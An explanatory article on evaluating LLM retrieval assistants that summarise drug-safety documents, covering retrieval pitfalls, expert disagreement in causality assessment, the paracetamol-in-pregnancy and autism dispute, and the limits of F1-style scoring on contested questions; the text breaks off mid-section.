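# Evaluating an LLM-based assistant that synthesises drug-safety documents when the ground truth is contested or multifactorial

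## What the assistant does and what safety staff use it for

Pharmacovigilance is the detection, assessment, understanding and prevention of harm from medicines. Trials before approval are too small and too short to reveal every harm, so drug companies and regulators keep collecting and studying reports for as long as a medicine is in use. Much of what they collect is free text. Some of these organisations now give their staff an assistant that retrieves passages from a document collection and has a language model write an answer from them. A safety physician can ask it whether a medicine has damaged the livers of patients who were also taking a second medicine, and get a few paragraphs with references within seconds. An evaluation has to establish how far the physician can rely on those paragraphs, which is hard when experts disagree about the answer or when the liver damage had several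 causes.

### The people and the documents

Companies, health authorities, monitoring centres, universities and doctors in the clinic all do this work, according to *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a guidance report from CIOMS, an international medical-sciences council. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency (EMA), national regulators and the companies that hold marketing authorisations share the task of finding safety problems, according to EMA's *Signal management*.

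Their basic document is the case report, which describes a suspected adverse reaction in one patient (formally, an individual case safety report). Under the definitions in EMA's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Annex I* (2024), a valid report needs only an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, a suspected reaction and a suspect medicine. Two lines from a pharmacist can meet that standard, even without doses, dates or test results. The current international rules for handling these reports, EMA's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), took effect in the EU on 18 March 2026.

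Safety staff distinguish an adverse event from an adverse reaction, so an answer that swaps the two terms changes the claim. An event is anything untoward that happens to a patient who has taken a medicine, whatever the cause. It becomes a reaction when a causal link is at least a reasonable possibility.

EMA's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) explains that the EU's database of suspected adverse reaction reports holds over 31.2 million reports on about 17.9 million cases, because one case can have an initial report and several follow-ups. Counting each report as a separate patient therefore overstates the harm, as does an assistant that summarises an initial report and its follow-up as two cases.

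A signal is information suggesting a new or changed link between a medicine and an event, strong enough to investigate but not proof. Another illness or medicine may be the cause. One case report is seldom enough to raise a signal. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre (UMC) in Sweden works with the World Health Organization (WHO). Its staff review the literature and assess a series of similar cases against the Bradford Hill criteria, a 1965 set of considerations for judging causation, according to UMC's *Clinical assessment*.

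In 2025 EMA's staff reviewed 1,201 potential signals in detail. The agency's safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 validated by EMA and 27 by the member states. EMA calls a signal "confirmed" when it deserves discussion at EU level, whether or not the medicine caused the event. A "refuted" signal is one for which nobody can establish a causal link at that time. A language model that gives these words their everyday meaning will present open questions as settled.

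Causality assessment is a judgement of how likely it is that a medicine caused an event. For single cases, many assessors use the WHO-UMC system, which has six categories.

| Category | What the assessor finds |
|---|---|
| Certain | Plausible timing; no disease or other medicine explains the event; plausible response to stopping the medicine; a specific, recognised type of event; recurrence on restarting, if necessary |
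| Probable / likely | Reasonable timing; other causes unlikely; clinically reasonable response to stopping |
| Possible | Reasonable timing; a disease or another medicine could also explain the event; information on stopping may be missing |
| Unlikely | Timing makes a link improbable; other causes offer plausible explanations |
| Conditional / unclassified | A proper assessment needs more data, or assessors are still examining them |
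| Unassessable / unclassifiable | Information is insufficient or contradictory, and nobody can supplement or verify it |

Most cases are rated "possible" or "probable". WHO-UMC acknowledges that individual judgements may differ, and that the method cannot prove a connection between a medicine and an event or measure how much the medicine contributed. If an answer cites nine "possible" cases of liver injury, each may have another explanation.

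Much of a company's collection consists of two longer kinds of document. A clinical study report gives a full account of one trial, including its design, results and listings of adverse events. In a periodic safety update report, which is written at set times after approval, the company evaluates a medicine's benefits against its risks. Its contents go out of date; for example, a signal still under evaluation in one report may be closed in the next.

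Staff use all of this material to assess signals, write periodic reports and answer regulators' questions. According to CIOMS, searching, reading and summarising it takes a lot of time and labour, which is the reason for using an assistant.

### How the assistant produces an answer

The usual method is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes what it finds to the language model along with the question. Without retrieval, the model has only what it learned in training. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* identifies the use of an organisation's own knowledge and databases as a key challenge, because research and clinical work need specialised, up-to-date information. In *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance*, a review of 83 studies, Kim,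 Oh and Jeong (2026) cite a rise in data-retrieval accuracy from 8.3% to 78.3% with retrieval-augmented generation.

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into passages, often a few paragraphs long. A cut in the wrong place can separate a finding from its conditions. Suppose a study report has a table headed "Patients under 65", and beneath it the sentence "No serious liver events occurred." If the heading falls in one passage and the sentence in the next, the sentence appears to cover patients of every age. Footnotes, units and column headings are just as easy to lose.

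An embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that gives its position in a space of many dimensions. Texts with similar meanings get nearby positions, so a search for "liver injury" can find a passage on "hepatotoxicity" even though the terms share no words. The positions reflect a passage's subject more reliably than its conclusion, so "the medicine caused liver injury" and "the medicine did not cause liver injury" may lie close together. Older company documents may refer to a medicine by a laboratory code that the embedding model does not connect with the later brand name.

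When a question arrives, the software turns it into a vector too and looks for the nearest passages. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question vector *q* and a passage vector *p*,

similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software gives the model only the passages with the highest values, perhaps ten. If ten successive periodic reports contain nearly the same paragraph, those versions can take all ten places. This method is poorly suited to questions such as "how many cases were there?" because ten passages may contain only a fraction of the cases.

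Designers must also decide what the tool does when good matches are scarce. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (2026) describes a tool that looks up cases already scored by experts. For one of its questions, the tool first searches for cases on the same medicine. If it finds fewer than three suitable ones, it searches related medicines, with the whole collection as a fallback. The model's prompt includes the similarity score and a note of how far the search had to widen. Without that note, the model could present evidence about a related medicine as evidence about the medicine in question.

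Finally, the model receives the question, the selected passages and a set of standing instructions, and writes the answer with its references. The answer may contain hallucinations, which CIOMS defines as generated content that is incorrect or misleading but appears authoritative. *Mechanism-aware and safety-validated AI for drug repurposing* lists fabricated claims and inaccurate citations among the known faults of language models, and warns that these models may repeat positive findings while leaving out negative evidence, doses or adverse effects. Such omissions are hard to spot because every sentence in the answer may still be true.

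The risk grows with synthesis, where the assistant combines several documents into a statement that none of them contains. Kim and colleagues found that models performed more consistently when extracting and classifying information than in open-ended reasoning about it. On clinical notes, the models were better at detecting medicines and events than at judging whether a medicine had caused an event. The assistant can also answer the same question differently on another day, so one good answer is weak evidence that the next will be good.

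### CIOMS Use Case G

The best public description of such an assistant inside a safety department is Use Case G, one of eight use cases in an appendix to a report on AI by the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS). CIOMS is a non-profit body that WHO and UNESCO founded in 1949 (Durand, 2025, *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*). Its working group on AI first met in 2022, and CIOMS's *Working Group XIV* page dates the report's publication to 4 December 2025. The use case comes from a member organisation that CIOMS does not name. CIOMS adds that many companies and regulators are exploring similar technology, including the US Food and Drug Administration with its assistant Elsa.

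The company had hundreds of thousands of documents containing safety information, including clinical study reports, regulatory dossiers, old safety analyses and signal assessments. Its developers built a search tool on a private deployment of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 series, which OpenAI has since followed with stronger models. Staff type a question into a web page. The software finds related passages in a private vector store and sends them to the model with the question and the company's instructions. Access depends on a person's role. Safety staff cannot see unblinded trial data, which show the treatment each patient received, and the same limit applies to the tool's answers. An evaluator therefore needs to know whose access rights a test used, because two people asking the same question may be searching different collections.

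CIOMS gives one example of a query, "EMA expedited reporting". The tool found the relevant documents and returned tables summarising the rules for urgent reports, with references. This is useful to someone configuring a safety database, but it is easy to evaluate because the rules are written down and an expert can look them up. Success on this query is little evidence that the tool can answer harder questions, such as whether a medicine contributed to liver failure in patients who had other risk factors. The company also plans to use the tool to summarise literature for signal detection and possibly to support benefit-risk assessment.

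The team's main difficulties were high and unpredictable costs, a shortage of AI expertise, and data privacy and security. It responded with cost controls, better prompts and indexing, and security protocols. It also wrote guidelines on phrasing questions and held regular feedback sessions.

For quality control, users checked by hand whether the tool returned relevant results, retrieved the correct information and summarised its sources accurately, and they reported back to the developers. CIOMS states that "no formal metrics were collected". Users remained accountable for the output, as the subject experts responsible for reviewing and verifying it, but they had no figure for how often the tool was wrong.

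CIOMS cautions that the company built the tool before the guidance existed, so its practices "may not fully align with the best practices or recommendations". The guidance calls for performance results on test sets that are described along with their reference standards. The project was also still limited in scope, and the company intends to collect users' quality assessments systematically as it develops. Informal checking is a sensible way to start, but it provides little support for the wider uses the company plans.

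### What the users' checks could show

A user who looks up a cited document can check whether it exists, whether it concerns the right medicine and whether the answer reports it correctly. Someone who knows the medicine well may also notice a wrong dose or a missing warning. These checks find faults that developers can fix, and in this case they led to work on clearer instructions, contextual prompts and downloadable source files.

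If the collection holds forty documents relevant to a question and the tool retrieves twelve, the user sees twelve relevant documents and has no reason to suspect that the other twenty-eight exist. Someone would discover the omission only by running a separate search or remembering a missing document.

CIOMS doesn't report how many answers users checked or how many were wrong, so readers can't calculate an error rate. Even if users had found no errors, the number of answers checked would matter, because finding none in 20 randomly chosen answers rules out only error rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. The users' questions were probably not a random sample either, since people tend to ask about their current work. The company also observed better accuracy after moving to newer models, but without a baseline figure, readers can't tell how much accuracy improved or whether it fell for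 some kinds of question.

This kind of feedback doesn't show when users disagree, for example when one physician finds a summary of liver cases fair and another finds it alarmist. CIOMS describes no exercise in which two people independently judged the same answer, so the company could not have known how often users disagreed.

*Automating pharmacovigilance evidence generation* (Painter, Chalamalasetti and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 for a related task, turning plain-language questions into database queries. It tested the model in three phases with queries of varying complexity, with and without a document explaining the business context. Performance on this task can be measured because a tester can run a query and compare the result with the correct one, which isn't possible for a few paragraphs on whether a medicine harms the liver.

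The evaluator of an assistant like the one in Use Case G therefore has to check whether it found the right documents, whether its answer matches what they contain, and whether its overall judgement is defensible. An assistant can pass one of these checks and fail another. It might retrieve every relevant document about the liver cases and report each one accurately, but still blame the medicine when most of the patients also had hepatitis. It might also reach a conclusion that experts accept while citing a study of a different medicine. To find missing documents, the evaluator has to search the collection independently. A careful reader has to compare the answer with its sources, and experts have to assess the judgement, though they may disagree.

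## Sorting questions by the kind of answer they allow

The importance of each of these checks depends on the question. An evaluator can score a dose against a table in a study report, but cannot look up whether a medicine deserves a new warning. The first step is therefore to collect the questions staff expect to ask and sort them into four kinds. Without sorting, an assistant that gets 90 look-ups right and all 10 judgements wrong scores 90%, which hides its failure on the harder questions.

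| Kind of question | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| One fact in one document | What was the highest daily dose in a particular trial? | A single passage settles it for any competent reader |
| Complete list | Which patients in the trial programme had a serious liver event? | Leaving out one item makes the answer wrong |
| Multifactorial explanation | Why did a patient with hepatitis B, who was taking two medicines that can harm the liver, develop liver failure? | Experts agree that an answer naming only one cause is wrong |
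| Contested judgement | Do the liver cases justify a new warning? | Qualified experts who have seen the same evidence reach different conclusions |

Even a look-up question needs a date if its answer can change. The maximum dose in last year's product information may differ from this year's, and both documents may be in the collection.

A question that asks for a list of cases needs a case definition as well as a cut-off date. One physician may count every patient with raised liver enzymes as a liver case, while another counts only those with symptoms. Their lists will differ because the question is badly worded, not because it is contested. If the question states both the definition and the date, it has one correct answer.

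Multifactorial and contested questions are the easiest to confuse. If experts agree that hepatitis B and both medicines contributed to the liver failure, the evaluator can use those three causes as a checklist. To find out whether they agree, the evaluator can have at least three experts answer separately from the same documents and then compare their reasons. Sometimes a disagreement ends when one expert points out a blood test that the others overlooked. If they still disagree about whether the second medicine contributed at all, that part of the question is contested.

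Many real questions need more than one kind of answer. "How many patients had liver failure, and did the medicine cause it?" needs a list and then a judgement, so the evaluator should split it and score the parts separately.

### Why an answer can be unsettled

Recording why a question has no settled answer is helpful because a good reply depends on the reason. Asking what would end the disagreement is a useful way to find the reason.

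Some questions can't be answered without more data. If nobody tested a patient's liver before treatment, for example, experts can't tell whether damage found later was already there. The assistant should name the missing test rather than guess its result.

Studies can also conflict because researchers measured exposure differently, followed different patients or adjusted for different variables. More studies of the same design may not resolve the conflict. A reply has to explain how the designs differ and which results deserve more weight.

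Several causes can contribute to the same event. If there were three, the uncertainty may lie only in the wording of a question about "the cause", and more research won't reduce the three to one.

Experts may agree on the size of a risk and still disagree about what to do. One regulator may warn patients about a possible harm, while another waits for stronger evidence because a warning could lead patients to switch to a more dangerous medicine. More facts about the medicine may not settle this disagreement, so the assistant should report the risk estimate separately from the regulators' decisions.

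Finally, two documents may differ only because one is older. The assistant should then put them in date order and explain what changed, because presenting a 2019 assessment and a 2026 assessment as opposing views would suggest a dispute that doesn't exist.

### How far experts agree on causality

Causality assessment is a good place to measure disagreement, because experts apply written methods to the same cases. Under the WHO-UMC system, the assessor reads the case and picks the category whose description fits best. The Naranjo scale uses points instead. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the scale has ten questions, each worth between −1 and +2 points. They cover earlier reports of the reaction, timing, the effects of stopping and restarting the medicine, other causes, placebo, drug levels,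 dose, the patient's history and objective confirmation. A total of 0 or less means "doubtful", 1 to 4 "possible", 5 to 8 "probable" and 9 or more "definite".

Suppose a woman's liver tests become abnormal a week after she starts a medicine that can injure the liver, and she recovers after stopping it. On the Naranjo scale, her case scores 1 point for the earlier reports, 2 for the timing, 1 for the recovery and 1 for the laboratory results, for a total of 5. The assessor then adds 2 points if nothing else could have caused the injury, which makes the case "probable" at 7, or subtracts 1 if something else could have, which makes it "possible" at 4. The same judgement largely separates "probable" from "possible" in the WHO-UMC system, so both methods require it.

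Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Values from 0.41 to 0.60 are usually labelled "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", as *Performance of a trigger tool for detecting adverse drug reactions* sets out.

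In *Development and Inter-Rater Reliability of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Causality Assessment*, seven investigators used the Naranjo scale on the same 40 cases and reached an overall kappa of 0.45. They rated 61% of cases "probable", 36% "possible" and 3% "definite". If they had assigned ratings at random in those proportions, any two investigators would have agreed about half the time, so a kappa of 0.45 corresponds to agreement on roughly 73% of cases.

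Kappas for individual pairs of raters varied widely around the average, from 0.27 to 0.86. An evaluator who recruited only two experts could conclude that the cases were easy or that most were contested, depending on the pair, which is the reason to use more than two.

The same seven people then assessed the same cases with a new method, the Liverpool tool. They rated 45% of the cases "definite", up from 3% with the earlier method, and their agreement was again moderate. Because a rating can depend on the method, an answer that reports one should also name the method used.

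Agreement can be higher when experts first discuss how to apply the rules. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre*, three experts used the WHO-UMC categories to set a standard for scoring language models. They aimed for a kappa of at least 0.50, with no medicine on which all three chose different categories. They missed this target on the first five cases, discussed their differences, and reached 0.641 on five new cases. In the main study they reached 0.762 on 337 assessments. *Expert-referenced evaluation of large language models for primary suspect drug identification* used a similar procedure with three clinical pharmacy experts, who also failed their first pilot and then reached 0.75 on 325 assessments.

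These later figures come from people who had just agreed on how to read the rules, and another group might agree on a different reading. An evaluator who wants to know how contested a question is should keep the experts' first, separate answers as well as the agreed ones.

Heckmann and colleagues' study is an outlier because its two assessors, a pharmacist and a senior doctor, agreed on every question in all 150 reports. An evaluator would want to know whether the two worked independently before treating this agreement as typical of experts. The paper also uses the name WHO-UMC for a four-step vaccine procedure with outcomes such as "indeterminate", so its results don't describe the six-category system.

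Agreement also depends on what the experts judge. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool*, six reviewers assessed whether 50 reactions could have been avoided and reached a kappa of only 0.31. A panel that agrees well on causes may still disagree about whether a doctor should have prevented the harm.

### A worked dispute: paracetamol in pregnancy and autism

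On 22 September 2025, President Donald Trump and senior US health officials linked autism to the use of paracetamol (known in the US as acetaminophen, or often by the brand name Tylenol) in pregnancy. The same day, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that it had started the process of changing the label to reflect evidence that use in pregnancy "may be associated with" a higher risk of autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in children.

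The FDA cited several large cohort studies, which follow groups of people over time, including the Nurses' Health Study II and the Boston Birth Cohort. It also acknowledged that "a causal relationship has not been established" and that contrary studies exist. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the precautionary principle might lead many women to avoid the medicine, but that using it remained reasonable in some situations. *New medical guidance affirms Tylenol safety during pregnancy* (The Highland County Press, 2026) reports that the president went further, saying his administration had found the medicine to be a likely contributing cause.

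European regulators left their advice unchanged. EMA reviewed studies of children's development in 2019, found the results inconclusive and could not establish a link (*Use of paracetamol during pregnancy unchanged in the EU*). It advises that women can take paracetamol in pregnancy when they need it, at the lowest effective dose and for the shortest possible time. The UK regulator, MHRA (2025), said on 23 September that recent studies "do not show a causal association" and that autism has many potential contributing factors.

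Italy's regulator, AIFA, made a stronger claim that day than EMA or MHRA. According to its *Use of paracetamol during pregnancy* (2025), the available data show no association with a higher risk of autism. Taken literally, this is too strong, because many studies do show an association, and the disagreement is over what explains it. An assistant that summarises all three agencies as having "found no association" misreports the positions of EMA and MHRA.

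In their critical appraisal in *Paracetamol in Pregnancy*, Tunnicliffe, Cumpston and colleagues (2026) say the claims on the US side drew on a 2025 review of 46 studies by Prada and colleagues. That review reported "strong evidence of a likely association". Tunnicliffe and colleagues object that the reviewers published no plan in advance, used averages that hid serious flaws in individual studies, and counted how many studies had statistically significant results. The review's senior author, Andrea Baccarelli, declared that he was an expert witness in litigation over the medicine, but the review did not explain how the team managed this conflict of interest.

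Counting studies is a poor guide here, even when most of them agree. *Acetaminophen's Role in Autism and ADHD* describes a 2021 statement by scientists and doctors who found an association in 26 of 29 observational studies. Women often take paracetamol for fever or infection, which may themselves affect a child's development. Parents also pass on genes that affect the chance of autism. If most of the 29 studies did not separate these influences from the medicine's effect, they could be wrong in the same direction.

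The best-known attempt to separate them is a Swedish study of about 2.48 million children, published by Ahlqvist and colleagues in 2024. The narrative review *Paracetamol in pregnancy: Navigating clinical uncertainty* reports that, in the whole group, autism was 0.09 percentage points more common among exposed children. The researchers then compared siblings whose mother had used paracetamol in one pregnancy but not in another, and the association disappeared. Siblings share a home and many of their genes, so this comparison largely removes those influences.

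Prada and colleagues criticised this design, and some of their criticisms are reasonable. The Swedish records show paracetamol use in only about 7.5% of pregnancies, whereas other studies find about 50%. If the true figure was 50%, nearly half of the supposedly unexposed children had been exposed, which would obscure any real difference between the groups. Comparing siblings also leaves fewer families to analyse. And if the medicine does harm through a biological process that siblings share, the comparison could remove part of a real effect.

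Tunnicliffe and colleagues reply that the sibling analysis still had over 31,000 participants, and that midwives recorded the information during pregnancy, which reduces errors of memory. They accept that the concerns are valid, but consider it unclear how much they affect the conclusion. Nobody has established the shared biological process that the last criticism requires. According to *Paracetamol in Pregnancy: Reassurance Amidst Uncertainty*, smaller studies that measured traces of the medicine found stronger associations, but they had too few participants, may have suffered from selection bias and did not match the large cohorts.

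Since then, most new evidence has favoured the European position. In January 2026, EMA added a review from a Lancet journal, which found no evidence that recommended doses raise the risk of autism, ADHD or intellectual disability. In June, the US Society for Maternal-Fetal Medicine reaffirmed paracetamol as the first choice for pain and fever in pregnancy. Another sibling comparison that month also found no link (Cunningham, 2026, *Acetaminophen in pregnancy shows no link to autism or ADHD, again*).

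A review of seven meta-analyses, covering over 3 million participants, followed in September. The small associations approached zero in the better studies, according to WSOC TV's *New review finds no link between Tylenol, autism or ADHD* (2026). Dolan (2026), in *The stronger the evidence, the weaker the link between prenatal acetaminophen*, apparently describes the same review and adds that small associations remained in some analyses. A "no link" headline can therefore overstate the finding it reports.

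In July 2026 a US appeals court revived more than 500 lawsuits against Kenvue, the maker of Tylenol, according to Claims Journal's *US Appeals Court Revives Hundreds of Private Lawsuits Linking Tylenol to Autism* (2026). A lower court had excluded the testimony of Baccarelli and two other experts. The appeals judges found the experts' interpretations acceptable on a subject where scientists "may, and in fact do, disagree", and stressed that they were not deciding whether Tylenol causes autism. The court later refused to reconsider, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Denies Rehearing In Tylenol Autism Suits*.

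The question is still contested, though the two sides are far from equal. The FDA and EMA disagree less than the headlines suggested. Neither claims that paracetamol has been shown to cause autism, but they differ over how much weight to give the association and whether it justifies a warning, partly because they set different thresholds for action.

### What a good synthesis would have to say

If a safety physician asks the assistant whether paracetamol in pregnancy causes autism, a good answer in December 2026 would include these points:

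- Nobody has established that it does, and the better-designed studies mostly point away from a causal link.
- Many observational studies found a small association, which fever, infection, genes or other family influences could explain.
- The association disappeared when researchers compared siblings, although the Swedish study probably missed much of the paracetamol use.
- In September 2025 FDA began a label change as a precaution, while EMA kept its advice. Both positions need their dates.
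- Some qualified scientists still argue for a link, and at least one of them has been a paid witness.
- Untreated fever can harm the fetus, and so can alternatives such as ibuprofen.

The answer should open with its conclusion, so that a physician who reads only the first two sentences learns that causation is unproven and that most of the stronger evidence is against it. An answer that leaves the reader to work this out is a poor synthesis, even if every paragraph is accurate.

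The last point matters because advice about paracetamol changes what people do. The Highland County Press cites a Lancet study that found emergency-department orders of paracetamol for pregnant patients fell 10% in the months after the president's remarks. Some of those patients may have gone without treatment for a fever.

### Plain errors in contested questions

When a question is labelled "contested", experts disagree about particular points, and an evaluator can check the rest of the answer as strictly as any look-up. The label therefore does not excuse poor work, though a developer could try to defend almost any answer by pointing out that experts disagree.

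The state of the label is one example. In September 2025, Pharmaceutical Technology reported that makers "are required to warn" pregnant users from then on, but FDA had only started the process of changing the label. The Highland County Press found that the label had not changed by June 2026. The claim about a requirement was false whatever a person believes about autism, and an assistant that retrieved the article could repeat it with a correct citation.

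Numbers can be wrong too. In *Prenatal exposure to paracetamol and risk of autism spectrum disorder*, Oliveira, Lemos and colleagues (2026) pooled several studies and reported that exposure raised the odds of autism by 18%. In their comments on that paper, Amorim, Delgado and colleagues (2026) point out that a Swedish study supplied 95.7% of the statistical weight. Oliveira's team had entered an odds ratio of 1.18 for it, but Amorim and colleagues could not find this number in the Swedish paper. They found hazard ratios of 1.05 for the whole population and 0.98 for siblings. A hazard ratio compares how quickly diagnoses occur in two groups, and a value of 1 means no difference.

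An assistant could report the 18% exactly as published and still mislead its reader. The figure would match the cited article, and only a check against the original study would reveal the problem. The narrative review that describes the Swedish study gives the sibling figure as 0.99 rather than 0.98. The difference has no medical importance, but checking the original paper can settle which figure is right.

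Omissions can be just as clearly wrong. An answer that reports FDA's label change but leaves out its statement that causation isn't established misrepresents FDA's position. One that cites the Nurses' Health Study II without mentioning a sibling comparison omits the main evidence against a causal link. It is also wrong to cite the Swedish study as proof of safety without mentioning the missing records of use, which are the study's main weakness.

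Some statements are correct when published but become false later. Tunnicliffe and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that a judge had dismissed the Tylenol litigation, and this was correct until the appeals court revived the litigation in July. An assistant that repeats the statement today gives the physician a false answer, even if it quotes the source accurately.

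## Why counting true and false positives breaks down

Many pharmacovigilance studies score a language model by counting its right and wrong answers. The method suits tasks with two possible answers, such as deciding whether an abstract mentions an adverse event. But on multifactorial or contested questions, the score may depend more on the choice of experts than on the assistant.

### The four counts

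To count errors, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which is the set of answers, labels or lists of points that the output has to match. If every question has a yes-or-no answer, each reply falls into one of the four cells of a table called a confusion matrix.

| | Yes in the reference standard | No in the reference standard |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers yes | True positive (TP) | False positive (FP) |
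| Assistant answers no | False negative (FN) | True negative (TN) |

The usual scores come from these counts:

precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

Precision is the share of the assistant's yes answers that are right. Recall is the share of the true yes answers that it finds. Medical papers often call them positive predictive value and sensitivity. F1 combines the two and stays low if either is low. For example, a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1 give an F1 of 0.18, although their ordinary average is 0.55. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, so it also depends on the true negatives.

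### Where counting works

Drug companies have to search medical journals for reports of harm from their products, and much of this work is making yes-or-no decisions. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications* (August 2026), Glaser, Raghu and colleagues at the drug company GSK tested a commercial language model on 89 abstracts that a specialist had already assessed. Twenty-five of the abstracts reported an adverse event. The model classified all 89 correctly, which gives 25 true positives, 64 true negatives and an F1 score of 1.

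Counting makes sense here because a competent reader can settle each case from the abstract, and the number of abstracts is fixed. But the sample is small, so finding no misses among 25 abstracts rules out only miss rates above about 11%, at 95% confidence. The model also identified all seven articles with information on pregnancy, which rules out only miss rates above about 35%.

Glaser and colleagues also had the model summarise the full articles, and judged 84 of the 89 summaries accurate. Complicated tables caused the five failures. This 94% accuracy rate is harder to interpret than the screening result, because each summary gets a single verdict whether it loses one number or an entire table.

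Fact extraction is easy to count too. Suppose a tester asks for the dose, start date and outcome in each of 40 case reports, which makes 120 facts, and the reports contain 100 of them. The assistant returns 96 values, and 90 are right. Its precision is 90/96, or 0.94, and its recall is 90/100, or 0.90. If a report lists a dose of 20 mg and the assistant returns 200 mg, the error counts as both a false positive and a false negative, because the assistant has given a wrong dose and missed the right one.

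### Where counting fails

Before counting anything, the evaluator has to decide what a positive answer is, and causality assessment has no agreed rule for this. In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026), experts sorted 337 drug-event pairs into the WHO-UMC categories, rating 5 "certain", 87 "probable" and 39 "possible". If "positive" means at least "probable", there are 92 positive pairs, but if "possible" counts too, there are 131. An assistant that rates all 39 "possible" pairs exactly as the experts did gets 39 true negatives under the first rule and 39 true positives under the second.

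A long answer can also contain both correct and incorrect claims. Suppose an answer about liver injury makes ten claims, and one of them gives the wrong dose. A single mark for the whole answer would either hide the error or ignore the nine correct claims. If the evaluator fails every answer that contains a mistake, longer answers fail more often. If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, an answer with ten claims has a 40% chance of containing an error, and an answer with twenty has a 64% chance. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem.

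Open text has no fixed number of true negatives. When an answer lists the side effects of a medicine, the true negatives are all the events it rightly leaves out, and an evaluator can count as many of these as they like. Suppose the answer names 20 real side effects, adds 10 false ones and misses 10. If the evaluator counts 60 true negatives, accuracy is 80%. If they count 9,960, accuracy is 99.8% for the same answer. F1 does not use true negatives, so it is 0.67 in both cases.

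An answer to a multifactorial question can be partly correct. If experts agree that hepatitis B and two medicines caused a patient's liver failure, an assistant that names hepatitis B and one medicine has found two of the three causes. A single yes-or-no verdict must score this answer the same as either a complete answer or one that names no correct cause. Counting each cause separately is better, but it still doesn't show whether the assistant understood that the second medicine was dangerous because the first had slowed its breakdown.

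The assistant may also reach the right verdict for a bad reason. It might call a reaction "probable" because the symptoms returned when the patient restarted the medicine, although the patient never restarted it. If the experts also chose "probable", but because of the timing, the answer counts as a true positive. With points-based methods such as the Naranjo scale, different totals can also lead to the same category. In *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, assessments made with the tool matched the experts' Naranjo category for 79.4% of drug-event pairs, but matched their total score for only 71.6%. In about 8% of pairs, the category matched but the total did not.

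F1 gives false positives and false negatives equal weight, which CIOMS lists among the score's assumptions. Suppose a collection contains 20 real links between medicines and serious harm. One assistant misses four of them and raises no false alarms. Another finds all 20 and raises five false alarms. Both have an F1 of 0.89, but the first has overlooked four dangers, while the second has added a few hours of checking. F2, a version of the score that gives more weight to recall, is 0.83 for the first assistant and 0.95 for the second. The evaluator should choose the weights before seeing the results. Even then, using one weight for all misses counts an overlooked case of liver failure the same as an overlooked headache.

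Finally, the right answer may be that the evidence conflicts. An accurate reply about paracetamol and autism would say that nobody has established a causal link but some qualified scientists still argue for one, which fits none of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Scoring this reply as a "no" ignores the disagreement among scientists. Leaving such replies out of the score would let an assistant avoid every hard question by answering that experts disagree.

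### A worked example with 100 questions

Suppose two experts, A and B, each answer 100 questions about whether a medicine caused an event. The assistant then answers the same questions.

| Experts' answers | Questions | Assistant answers yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 25 | 22 |
| Only A yes | 15 | 10 |
| Only B yes | 5 | 1 |
| Both no | 55 | 2 |

The experts agree on 80 questions. Expert A answers yes to 40% and Expert B to 30%, so they would agree on 54% by chance (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7). Their kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or 0.57, which is moderate agreement.

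Using A's answers as the reference standard, the assistant has 22 + 10 = 32 true positives. Using B's, it has 22 + 1 = 23. The other counts change too:

| Reference standard | TP | FP | FN | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 32 | 3 | 8 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Expert B | 23 | 12 | 7 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| The 80 agreed questions | 22 | 2 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

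A company that requires an F1 of at least 0.80 would accept the assistant if it had hired A and reject it if it had hired B. A qualified person can also fail this threshold, since B's F1 is 0.71 when A's answers are the reference standard.

Now suppose the developers improve the assistant so that it recognises all 20 disputed questions and replies that experts disagree, while its other answers stay the same. If the evaluator treats these replies as "no", F1 against A falls from 0.85 to 0.69, while F1 against B rises from 0.71 to 0.81. An evaluator who relied on A would conclude that the assistant had become much worse, although it now correctly reports that experts disagree.

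### Studies that treat expert consensus as the truth

Published studies usually combine several experts' answers into one reference standard. Ha and colleagues used the majority vote of three experts, with a fourth deciding when all three differed. The experts' agreement on the 55 cases was the kappa of 0.762 mentioned earlier. The best-scoring model and prompt matched the experts' category in 80% of assessments.

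The experts rated 205 of the 337 pairs "unlikely", so a model that gave that answer every time would have been 61% accurate. The worst combination of model and prompt was 58% accurate. The best combination had an F1 of 0.898 for "unlikely" and 0.794 for "probable", but only 0.293 for "possible". Of the pairs the experts rated "possible", it rated 41% "unlikely" and 32% "probable".

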